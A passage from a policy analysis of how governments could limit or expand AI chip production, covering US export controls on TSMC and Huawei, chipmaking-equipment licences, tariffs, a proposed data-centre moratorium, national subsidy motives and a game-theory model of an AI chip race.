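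From 15 May 2020, TSMC needed a licence for any new Huawei order, and it had until 14 September to ship existing ones, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* (2020). Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since the May date. TSMC ended shipments on 15 September. In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had closed Huawei's remaining route, which was to buy chips designed by others. The current rule, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, applies whenever a company with Huawei's designation is a buyer, intermediary or end user, and it covers unfinished wafers as well as finished chips.

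The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no power to close a fab in Taiwan, but it stopped TSMC from supplying one of its largest customers within four months. BIS could fine TSMC or bar it from receiving US goods, and TSMC can't run its fabs without American machines. Taiwan's government left the company free to comply, but in January 2021 China adopted a blocking statute that lets Chinese companies sue a multinational if its compliance with foreign law costs them money. TSMC still listed the statute as a risk in its 2024 annual report.

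The refusal changed who received TSMC's chips but had little effect on how many it made. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), C.C. Wei expected no problem filling the capacity Huawei had used, although the chief financial officer thought some short-term impact was inevitable. Taking the new rule into account, TSMC forecast revenue growth of more than 20 per cent for the year, and it raised its investment budget to $16–17 billion. Skadden (2020), another law firm, warned that the rule could over time push foreign chipmakers towards equipment from outside the United States. So far this shift has happened mostly in China.

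Fab operators also have to know who their customers are working for. In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for one customer might have gone to a restricted company. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits* (2025), that company was Huawei, and TSMC said its position in the supply chain limited what it could learn about end users. The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with further checks on fabs and packaging companies in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It now presumes that certain advanced logic chips leaving a fab or packaging plant are data-centre AI chips, unless the company can show otherwise.

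BIS tightened its export controls again with a rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Fabs and packagers now need a licence to transfer certain AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers with headquarters in Israel, for example, can't qualify as authorized. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it.

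### Licences for chipmaking machines

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to send an EUV machine to Taiwan, South Korea or China. The foreign trade minister decides, and no EUV machine has gone to China. In 2023 the Netherlands added a national licence for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, and in 2024 it extended this to some older models. Japan's trade ministry has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with an easier procedure for about 40 friendly destinations, including Taiwan and South Korea. PauseAI notes that the two governments coordinate with Washington under an unpublished agreement.

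The United States has also claimed authority over machines that other countries make. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable controls of their own, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. An ally that runs its own licensing system therefore keeps more control over export decisions.

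Refusing an export licence blocks new deliveries but leaves installed machines running, so the effect on output builds up over years. Licensing the machines used to stack HBM or on CoWoS packaging lines would target AI chips more precisely than licensing EUV machines, which also print phone processors.

South Korea's dispute with Japan shows what a country can do when a supplier restricts exports to it. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking materials, including some photoresists, to South Korea. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, threatened to end an intelligence-sharing pact and subsidised domestic substitutes. South Korean fabs kept running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

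### Spare parts and servicing

A government can act on a foreign factory faster by withholding service for its machines than by withholding new ones. In October 2022 BIS barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Within days, US toolmakers were withdrawing engineers from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker, and ASML had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But Yangtze Memory kept producing and bought more from Chinese toolmakers.

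No government has tried cutting off outside service to TSMC or Samsung, so it is uncertain how long a leading fab could run without it. The host state could encourage fabs to stockpile parts, take parts from idle machines or hire engineers whose employers no longer allowed them to help. These measures would not keep an EUV machine running indefinitely. PauseAI points out that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, and regards them as part of a ready-made way to pause AI. But press reports in 2024 described the switches as a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the Dutch government had ASML disable a working fab over the objections of Taiwan's government, every other customer would have reason to distrust ASML's machines. Using the switches would also stop the fab from making phone and car chips, not just AI chips.

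### Tariffs, subsidies and purchasing rules

A large importer can put pressure on foreign factories by restricting imports. Under section 232 of the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department has up to 270 days to investigate whether imports threaten national security. The president then has 90 days to decide on a remedy, which can be a tariff or a quota. In 2018 the United States agreed steel quotas with South Korea and Brazil under this law. A quota on imported AI chips would reduce sales in the largest market, but it wouldn't cover chips that American companies install abroad, and it would raise the value of every chip made in Arizona. The government has also avoided restricting its own AI companies. When it put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026, it exempted chips for US data centres.

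Exporting countries can retaliate with tariffs of their own, or offer investment in return for an exemption. Taiwan has chosen to offer investment.

Subsidies and public purchasing give a government weaker influence over foreign factories. From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips made by SMIC or two Chinese memory makers. Companies that took money under the CHIPS Act of 2022, including TSMC, had to agree not to expand advanced capacity in China by more than 5 per cent for ten years. That condition limits a foreign company's capacity in a third country, but it applies only to companies that accepted the money, and they can still build anywhere else.

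### Limits on domestic data centres

A country without fabs can still limit the data centres where chips run. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress* lists the bill as S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China.

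The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a moratorium. But the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could also veto it.

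A moratorium would affect chip factories slowly. Companies could fill the data centres they already have, replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity, and build in other countries. Taiwan and South Korea would not need a legal response, because their companies could look for other buyers. The supporters' stated reasons also have little to do with chip production. Most of the speakers in November talked about electricity prices, water and pollution, and a cheap supply of clean power would remove much of their case without changing the number of chips.

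### Whether existing powers could limit total output

Officials designed most of these powers to decide who may receive a product. The US regulations define an export as a shipment out of the United States, a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within one foreign country. Making a chip is none of these. A chip that goes from a fab in Arizona to a data centre in Texas never needs an export licence. On a plain reading, the final shipment from Taiwan to the United States doesn't need one either, though earlier transfers between companies in Taiwan may.

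The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to a limit on volume. It set cumulative ceilings on the computing power that most countries could import, with extra allowances for approved companies. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. The United States and 18 partners faced no ceiling, as Hmaidi and Chang explain in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*. TSMC could have made as many chips as before, so long as more of them went to those countries. The rule also exempted 10 European Union members but put the other 17 under quotas, which caused resentment even though the quotas were too high to matter much in the short run.

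BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Until then, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporting advanced AI chips required a licence for about 40 countries, and for anywhere in the world if the recipient had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. The new rule added five countries, along with data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may also need permission for chips it has already installed if it later starts serving such customers. US controls therefore now cover companies that rent computing power as well as those that buy chips, but whether they apply still depends on who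 the buyer or renter is.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security could try to cap the number of chips made by refusing enough export licenses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and courts have little power to review decisions under it. But American buyers could still buy the chips, and with supply this short, they would. Limiting the total would probably require Congress to pass a law that also covered domestic sales.

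Equipment licences are a better fit, and there is a partial precedent. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory in China, had long had standing permission to bring in American tools. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw that permission at the end of the year and would license what the fabs needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. This froze the capacity of foreign-owned factories in another country by restricting their suppliers. A freeze on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan could work the same way, but it would be much harder to justify, because BIS based the earlier one on the risk of helping China.

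The Dutch government would face a similar difficulty. When it decides on an export licence, EU law requires it to consider international commitments, foreign and security policy, the intended use of the machine and the risk of diversion. TSMC is a trusted customer making legal products, so refusing a licence on those grounds alone would risk a lawsuit from ASML. If the Netherlands had signed an agreement to limit production, it could cite that commitment. The US statute also lists fulfilling international obligations among its purposes. An agreement would therefore give both governments a firmer legal basis for using export licences to enforce it.

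### What four governments could order at home

| | Power over domestic production | Power over exports |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No general power to set a fab's output; influence through permits, electricity and a 6% stake in TSMC | Licences for "strategic high-tech commodities" under the Foreign Trade Act |
| United States | Defense Production Act lets the president prioritise orders and allocate materials for national defence | Export Control Reform Act |
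| China | Ministries already set output quotas in some industries; state-backed investors hold large stakes in SMIC | Export Control Law of 2020 |
| India | A 1951 law allows licensing of listed industries; subsidy contracts add conditions | Licences for dual-use goods under a 1992 trade law |

Taiwan's export law is the most important of these, since it covers most of the world's AI dies. The economics ministry can refuse a licence because of the destination or the buyer, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies. The government would need new legislation to limit output. In an emergency, the president can issue a decree with cabinet approval, but must submit it to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature refuses to confirm it. The opposition parties control the legislature, and TSMC is the island's most valuable company.

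An American president has somewhat more freedom to act. The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, could support an order directing scarce memory or packaging to defence work. An order to leave capacity idle would be hard to justify under the Act. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and a chip company would cite that case.

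China could impose a cap most easily, since it already sets annual quotas for mining rare earths. The difficulty is political, because its government wants many more AI chips. India has ample legal power to impose a cap but produces no AI chips.

### If the United States ordered a 50 per cent cut alone

If Congress gave BIS the authority it lacks, and BIS ordered every fab that uses US technology to halve its output of AI chips, production outside China would fall from about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, the pace of late 2025, to 9 million. No other government has agreed to such an order.

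TSMC would probably comply, as it did in 2020. It would have to find other work for only about 5 per cent of its 3 and 5 nm capacity, and phone and PC chips could fill much of that. Its packaging lines would be affected more. The main dispute with Taiwan would be over which fabs had to cut production. Washington would want Arizona to keep running, in which case nearly the whole reduction would fall on Taiwan. Taipei could object that the order was a way of moving the industry to America. AI dies from Arizona still go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so Taipei could respond by requiring export licences for the finished chips and issuing them slowly. It could also obstruct enforcement, because BIS would need production records from Taiwanese fabs and its regulations commit its officials abroad to follow the host country's laws as far as possible. Open defiance is unlikely, however, because Taiwan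 depends on American weapons.

South Korea would lose more. If the four big US designers halved their HBM purchases from the 2025 level, memory makers would lose roughly $16 billion a year in sales, about $13 billion of it at SK Hynix and Samsung. The two companies could convert some lines to ordinary memory, which is also in demand. But Chinese chip designers are short of HBM and would pay well for it. US rules already restrict such sales, but the South Korean government would have much less reason to help enforce them if nobody had consulted it about the cut. Samsung's logic fabs use American machines, so it couldn't safely take over the AI orders that TSMC had to refuse.

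The Dutch government would have little to do at first, because the order would limit chips and ASML sells the machines that make them. It would face a choice if TSMC or Samsung cancelled orders, or if the United States asked it to block deliveries to a fab that disobeyed. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the European Commission could propose adding the chip order to it. ASML would then have to break either European or American law. If it followed European law, the United States could stop it from making new EUV machines within months, because their light sources come from San Diego.

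China could ignore the order, because Huawei and SMIC have already lost access to most of what the United States could withhold. They would keep making as many chips as they could. If Huawei and Cambricon met their 2026 targets, which is a generous assumption, China's share of new AI computing power would rise from about 5 to 9 per cent without China making any extra chips. China could also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which required licences for goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Advanced chips were among the uses it said it would examine case by case. It suspended the rules a month later in a trade truce with Washington. If it brought them back, fabs in Taiwan and South Korea would need permission from both Washington and Beijing.

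## The case for making more chips at home

Most governments with influence over chip production want to increase it. Their officials describe AI chips as a source of military strength, exports and jobs, and they plan for the danger of a shortage or of a foreign supplier cutting them off. On this view, a government should help companies build fabs at home and refuse any limit on output. Countries differ greatly in what they would lose under a limit.

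### The United States

The American government wants to stay ahead in AI. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio co-wrote the plan with two others, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The plan's measures include faster permits for chip plants and a revival of American chipmaking.

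The government also wants to depend less on foreign factories, especially those in Taiwan. In January 2026 Trump declared that chip imports threatened national security, partly because radar, missiles and drones need advanced chips. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), includes the Commerce Department's finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 per cent of those it needs. That figure covers all kinds of chips, and the share for AI chips is close to zero because the memory and most of the packaging still come from Asia.

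The US government uses grants, tax credits and the threat of tariffs to bring factories to America. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that companies producing in the United States would pay no chip duties and that others should expect to pay them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). But the government has been careful not to make chips scarcer. It exempted US data centres from its January tariff on AI chips, and it left chips, servers and most chipmaking machines out of the tariffs it proposed in late November on goods from more than a dozen countries, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

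The November exemption may only mean that officials are still preparing a separate chip tariff. The January exemption is better evidence of their priorities. A tariff without exemptions would have helped the Arizona fabs but made American data centres more expensive, and the administration chose cheaper data centres.

### Taiwan and the "silicon shield"

Electronics make up well over half of Taiwan's exports. President Lai Ching-te said in October 2026 that the world would rely more on Taiwan as demand for AI grew (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities*, 2026). At a trade show the month before, he called Taiwan a stable supplier that had kept its promises to the world (The Straits Times, *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law*, 2026). If Taiwan's government ordered TSMC to turn customers away, it would damage that reputation, and some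 customers would try Samsung or Intel.

Many Taiwanese also believe that the chip industry protects them from attack. This idea is called the "silicon shield", after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison, and Lai's predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, used the phrase in a 2021 essay. The idea is that China would hesitate to start a war that could destroy factories its own economy needs, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the same factories.

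The claim about China has become weaker, at least for AI chips. Chinese customers provide little of TSMC's revenue, and US rules already keep the best AI chips from them. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026 (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). China still needs Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and the electronics it assembles for export, so a war would be very expensive. But its leaders claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips. It is also hard to credit the chips with the peace so far, because an invasion across the strait would be difficult and could mean war with the United States even if Taiwan made no chips.

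The claim about the United States is stronger for now, but American policy is undermining it. Lutnick argued in September 2025 that the United States could not protect Taiwan if it depended on Taiwan for nearly all its chips, and he proposed an even split of production. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree. American critics warn instead that the shield could trap the United States (Goldstein, 2026, *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*).

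Taipei made a concession earlier in 2026, promising more investment in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) quotes Tien Wu of ASE, the world's largest chip packaging and testing company, as saying of building abroad, "I don't think we have a choice". In his National Day speech, Lai tried to limit the loss by asking companies expanding overseas to anchor their supply chains more deeply in Taiwan, and he said the country could not rely on a single industry, as UA.News' *President Lai urges Taiwan to develop a chain of industries* reports.

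A production cap would probably weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" less than Taiwanese officials might fear. AI chips use few of TSMC's wafers, and the shield depends on how hard TSMC is to replace. If the world made half as many AI chips and TSMC still made nearly all of them, losing TSMC would be just as serious for the buyers. New fabs in Arizona weaken the shield more than a cap would. The worst outcome for Taiwan would be a cap that reduced its output while other countries' new fabs kept opening.

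### China

Chinese officials want chip factories at home because the United States has cut China off from foreign ones. Beijing treated the US export controls of October 2022 as a direct attack on China's rise, according to The Korea Times. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master core technologies such as advanced chips. That October the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other fields.

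The Chinese government evidently cares more about having AI chips that no foreign government can withhold than about having as many as possible. In 2026 it resisted efforts by Trump and Nvidia to bring the H200 back to the Chinese market, although domestic chips were scarce and mostly weaker. It later let a small number of companies buy the H200, but only in capped quantities.

For the same reason, China would probably reject a freeze on capacity at today's levels, which would make its small share of production permanent and keep it dependent on others. Former US officials say Chinese negotiators already linked progress on AI safety to the removal of the chip controls at talks in Geneva in 2024.

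### India

India's government says making more chips at home will bring jobs, self-reliance and a larger role in the world's chip industry, according to The Pioneer's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore ISM 2.0* (2026). In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.275 trillion rupees (about $13 billion) for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its chip programme. Officials expect it to attract about $40 billion of private investment. The first phase led to 12 approved projects, five of which had started commercial production by October, according to Outlook India's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Launches Semicon 2.0 Portal, Announces 12 More ECMS Approvals* (2026). Chips from the approved projects will go mostly into products such as appliances, cars and telecoms equipment, as Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026) reports.

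Jobs alone would be a weak reason to spend this much. The new phase aims to train 100,000 technicians and factory workers, according to Business Today's *Semicon 2.0* (2026). That works out to about $130,000 a job, though the budget also pays for chip design, research and equipment. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, puts more emphasis on India's place in the industry. He says the big chip companies seriously doubted India in 2022 and now have confidence in it.

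The programme could not pay for much leading-edge production. It covers 40 per cent of the eligible cost of a silicon fab, down from 50 per cent in the first phase, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre cuts silicon fab support to 40% under Semicon 2.0*. On a $20 billion fab that would be $8 billion, well over half the budget. India would therefore lose almost nothing today from a cap on AI chips. A ban on new advanced fabs would be harder to accept, because India has none and would give up the chance of ever building one.

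### What the subsidies change

Six governments support chip factories in quite different ways:

| Government | Main public support |
|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and a 35% tax credit on new plants |
| China | A third state chip fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) |
| India | Semicon 2.0, about $13 billion |
| Taiwan | Tax credits of 25% on research and 5% on advanced equipment |
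| South Korea | A 20% tax credit on large companies' investment in plant |
| Japan | Up to 1.2 trillion yen (about $8 billion) for TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto |

Outside China, these sums are small compared with what companies invest themselves. TSMC's investment budget for 2026 alone exceeds all the grants in the CHIPS Act. Subsidies mainly influence where a company builds. If governments stopped subsidizing fabs, more new ones would go to Taiwan, but the world would probably make nearly as many AI chips.

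Even people who want fewer AI chips benefit from spreading fabs across several countries, because it helps protect the supply of chips for phones and computers. A blockade of Taiwan or a severe earthquake there could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips. If TSMC moved 30 per cent of its advanced capacity abroad, the same event would stop about 63 per cent of the world's advanced capacity instead of nearly 90. The benefit depends on chip packaging moving abroad too.

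However, the same dispersal would make a later limit harder to agree on and inspect. A deal with Taiwan would now cover most advanced logic chips. Once the fabs under construction open, a limit would need at least Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and Japan. If each had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance of all four agreeing would be only 24 per cent. Governments influence one another, so the real odds could be better. But every new fab also has workers, local politicians and lenders who would lose from a limit, and inspectors would have to visit more sites under more legal systems.

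This objection seems serious for subsidies to advanced logic and packaging, but minor for India's programme, which mostly supports chips that no AI limit would cover. New fabs still depend on ASML's machines and a few memory makers, and inspectors could monitor those suppliers instead, so the objection isn't decisive. A government also gains legal power over a fab built on its territory. It could use the subsidy contract to secure more, for example by requiring the company to report its output of AI chips and to admit inspectors if the country later joins an agreement. Companies would accept such terms more easily before construction than after.

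### Chip firms, cloud companies and investors

Companies have much more money at stake than governments do. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. If a cap halved data-centre sales and prices stayed the same, Nvidia would lose about $215 billion in revenue a year, more than five times the CHIPS Act's grants.

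A cap on production would raise chip prices, because the same buyers would compete for fewer chips. Nvidia's gross margin is already 75 per cent. A mild cap might even increase Nvidia's and TSMC's profits at their customers' expense, as production quotas have sometimes done for oil exporters.

Nvidia would still have good reason to oppose a cap, because it has already committed to buying supplies and capacity for growth. These commitments reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase, and $203 billion falls due in the financial year that starts in early 2027. If a cap began that year, Nvidia could owe billions for memory it was not allowed to use, unless the law released it from those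 contracts.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy a large share of the chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. The industry welcomed the government's plans to build more, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from the chip designer Arm and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies.

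Investors are less enthusiastic. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The companies now borrow much of the money they spend. Five big technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bondholders would fear a cap that left data centres half empty. Some shareholders might welcome a cap that applied to every company, because a company that cut spending alone could lose customers to the others.

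### When expanding is the best choice

*US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, describes the AI race as a collective action problem in which any company or country that held back alone would give its rivals an advantage. A small example shows when this argument for expansion works and when it fails.

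Suppose states A and B each choose either to restrain chip production or to expand it. Expanding is worth 4 points to a state in revenue, jobs and security of supply. If only one state expands, it also gains a lead worth 6 points, and the other loses 6. More chips also endanger both states, for example through AI systems that nobody can control. Each state loses 4 points from this danger if one of them expands and 8 if both do. In the table, A's total comes first.

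| | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| **A expands** | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 by expanding and 0 by restraining. If B expands, A gets −4 by expanding and −10 by restraining. Expanding is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both expand and each gets −4, although each would have got 0 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

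More generally, let $g$ be the direct gain from expanding, $l$ the value of the lead, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the cost of the danger to each state when one or both expand. Expanding is best whatever the other state does if

$$g + l > d_1 \quad \text{and} \quad g + l > d_2 - d_1$$

In other words, the gain and the lead together must be worth more than the extra danger a state creates for itself by expanding. Both states do better under mutual restraint than in a race if $d_2 > g$. In the next table, $g = 4$ and $l = 6$ stay fixed and only the danger changes. The last four columns give A's total.

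| Danger ($d_1$, $d_2$) | Both restrain | Only A expands | Only B expands | Both expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1, 2) | 0 | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| Medium (4, 8) | 0 | 6 | −10 | −4 |
| High (12, 18) | 0 | −2 | −18 | −14 |

If the danger is low, each state's best choice is to expand, and a race leaves both better off than mutual restraint would, so neither has a reason to want a limit. Most people who favour making more chips see the situation this way.

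When both states see high danger, the danger from even one state expanding counts as a loss of 12, while the gain and the lead together are worth only 10. If B restrains, A now does best to restrain too. But if B expands, A still loses less by expanding, because B's expansion has already created most of the danger. A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so two frightened states could still race because neither trusts the other. A race also follows if A sees high danger but B sees medium danger, because B will expand whatever A does, and A will then expand too.

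The high-danger result depends on the assumption that the second state to expand adds less danger than the first. This is reasonable if one uncontrollable AI system could harm everyone. If the second state added another 12 points of danger, A would do best to restrain even if B expanded.

The example also exaggerates how much the United States would lose today by holding back somewhat on its own. Even if production outside China fell by half, it would still be roughly ten times China's. The gap will narrow if China comes close to building all the new fabs it plans.

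Real states can also respond to each other year after year. With medium danger, a state that broke a mutual limit would gain 6 points in the first year and then lose 4 in each later year, once its rival had expanded too. By the end of the third year, it would be worse off than if it had kept to the limit. The prospect of these losses discourages cheating only if the rival notices in time and one year's lead does not decide the race.

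### Which version governments appear to believe

American officials talk as if the danger were low, or at least much smaller than the danger of losing. The Action Plan provides for testing advanced AI models for national security risks, but its overall aim is to win. At the United Nations in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for international cooperation. Trump rejected the idea in his speech there, according to The Indian Express, and at his meeting with Xi that week he wanted to leave AI development largely as it was.

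Xi's public position is closer to the medium version. He stressed that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which implies a shared danger, but he has not suggested that this danger outweighs China's need for its own chips. Officials in Taiwan and India mostly discuss chips as a matter of trade, jobs and security of supply, so their case for expansion fits the low version.

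Governments' actions can't show which version they believe, because a state that expects its rivals to expand will usually expand in all three. Their statements are imperfect evidence too. A leader who privately feared the race but saw no way to stop it would have little reason to admit it and alarm investors and allies. Giving up a chance to expand because of the danger would be stronger evidence that a government feared the race, but none of the four has yet done so with chips.

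The evidence therefore favours the low version for the United States and something between low and medium for China. The governments have no reason to negotiate a limit if they are right about the danger. But Amodei and Altman, who know the technology better than most officials, both describe the danger as serious, although their companies are still building more powerful systems. If Amodei and Altman are right, both countries could gain from a limit that neither would adopt alone.

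## The case for restricting only rivals

Supporters of export controls also want to limit AI hardware, but only for rivals. They think the danger depends less on how many AI chips exist than on who owns them, so they want the United States and its allies to make as many as they can and keep them from China. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June gives the usual reasons: AI is changing the balance of military power, the United States and its allies lead in the technology behind it, and American security depends on keeping that lead.

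The Biden administration's last big chip rule was meant to spread American technology among partners while keeping "countries of concern" from training advanced AI, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some people who worry about AI safety also favor restricting only rivals, because a lead would give American developers time for safety work. This helps only if the leading companies use some of their lead to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected frontier AI to need.

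### Four years of controls

In October 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and many machines for making them. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips.

Since then, companies have found ways round the controls and BIS has responded with new ones. The first rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. It also required licences for exports to more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*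 (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less arithmetic power but plenty of memory. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and put 140 more organisations on its Entity List, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which amounted to a ban, and three months later it told Nvidia it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December, Trump announced that China could have the H200, a full-strength chip one generation behind Blackwell. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, with case-by-case review of licences. According to JD Supra, a 25 per cent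 tariff on advanced AI chips followed almost at once, and the government earned money on each H200 bound for China because the chips had to pass through the United States for testing.

### The rule on data centres in third countries

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. As demand for AI chips fell in China, it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

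The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is meant to end this. BIS published it in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) gives its document number as 2026-23529. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

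A company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must now find out who rents them. If the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use. The threshold of about 760 H100s applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. To use 100,000 H100s without triggering the rule, a Chinese developer would have to spread them over more than 130 unlinked sites. Chips scattered this way would be useless for a large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but they might work for serving a finished model to users.

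The rule leaves one large gap. It doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now argues that its 2023 rules already forbade some of these rentals. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who followed the earlier advice has grounds to object, and a court may eventually have to decide who was right.

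### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States needs other governments' help to enforce these controls and has been building a group of partners called Pax Silica. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025, and India joined in February 2026. The group's aims include joint investment and less dependence on suppliers that could use their position as a threat, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026).

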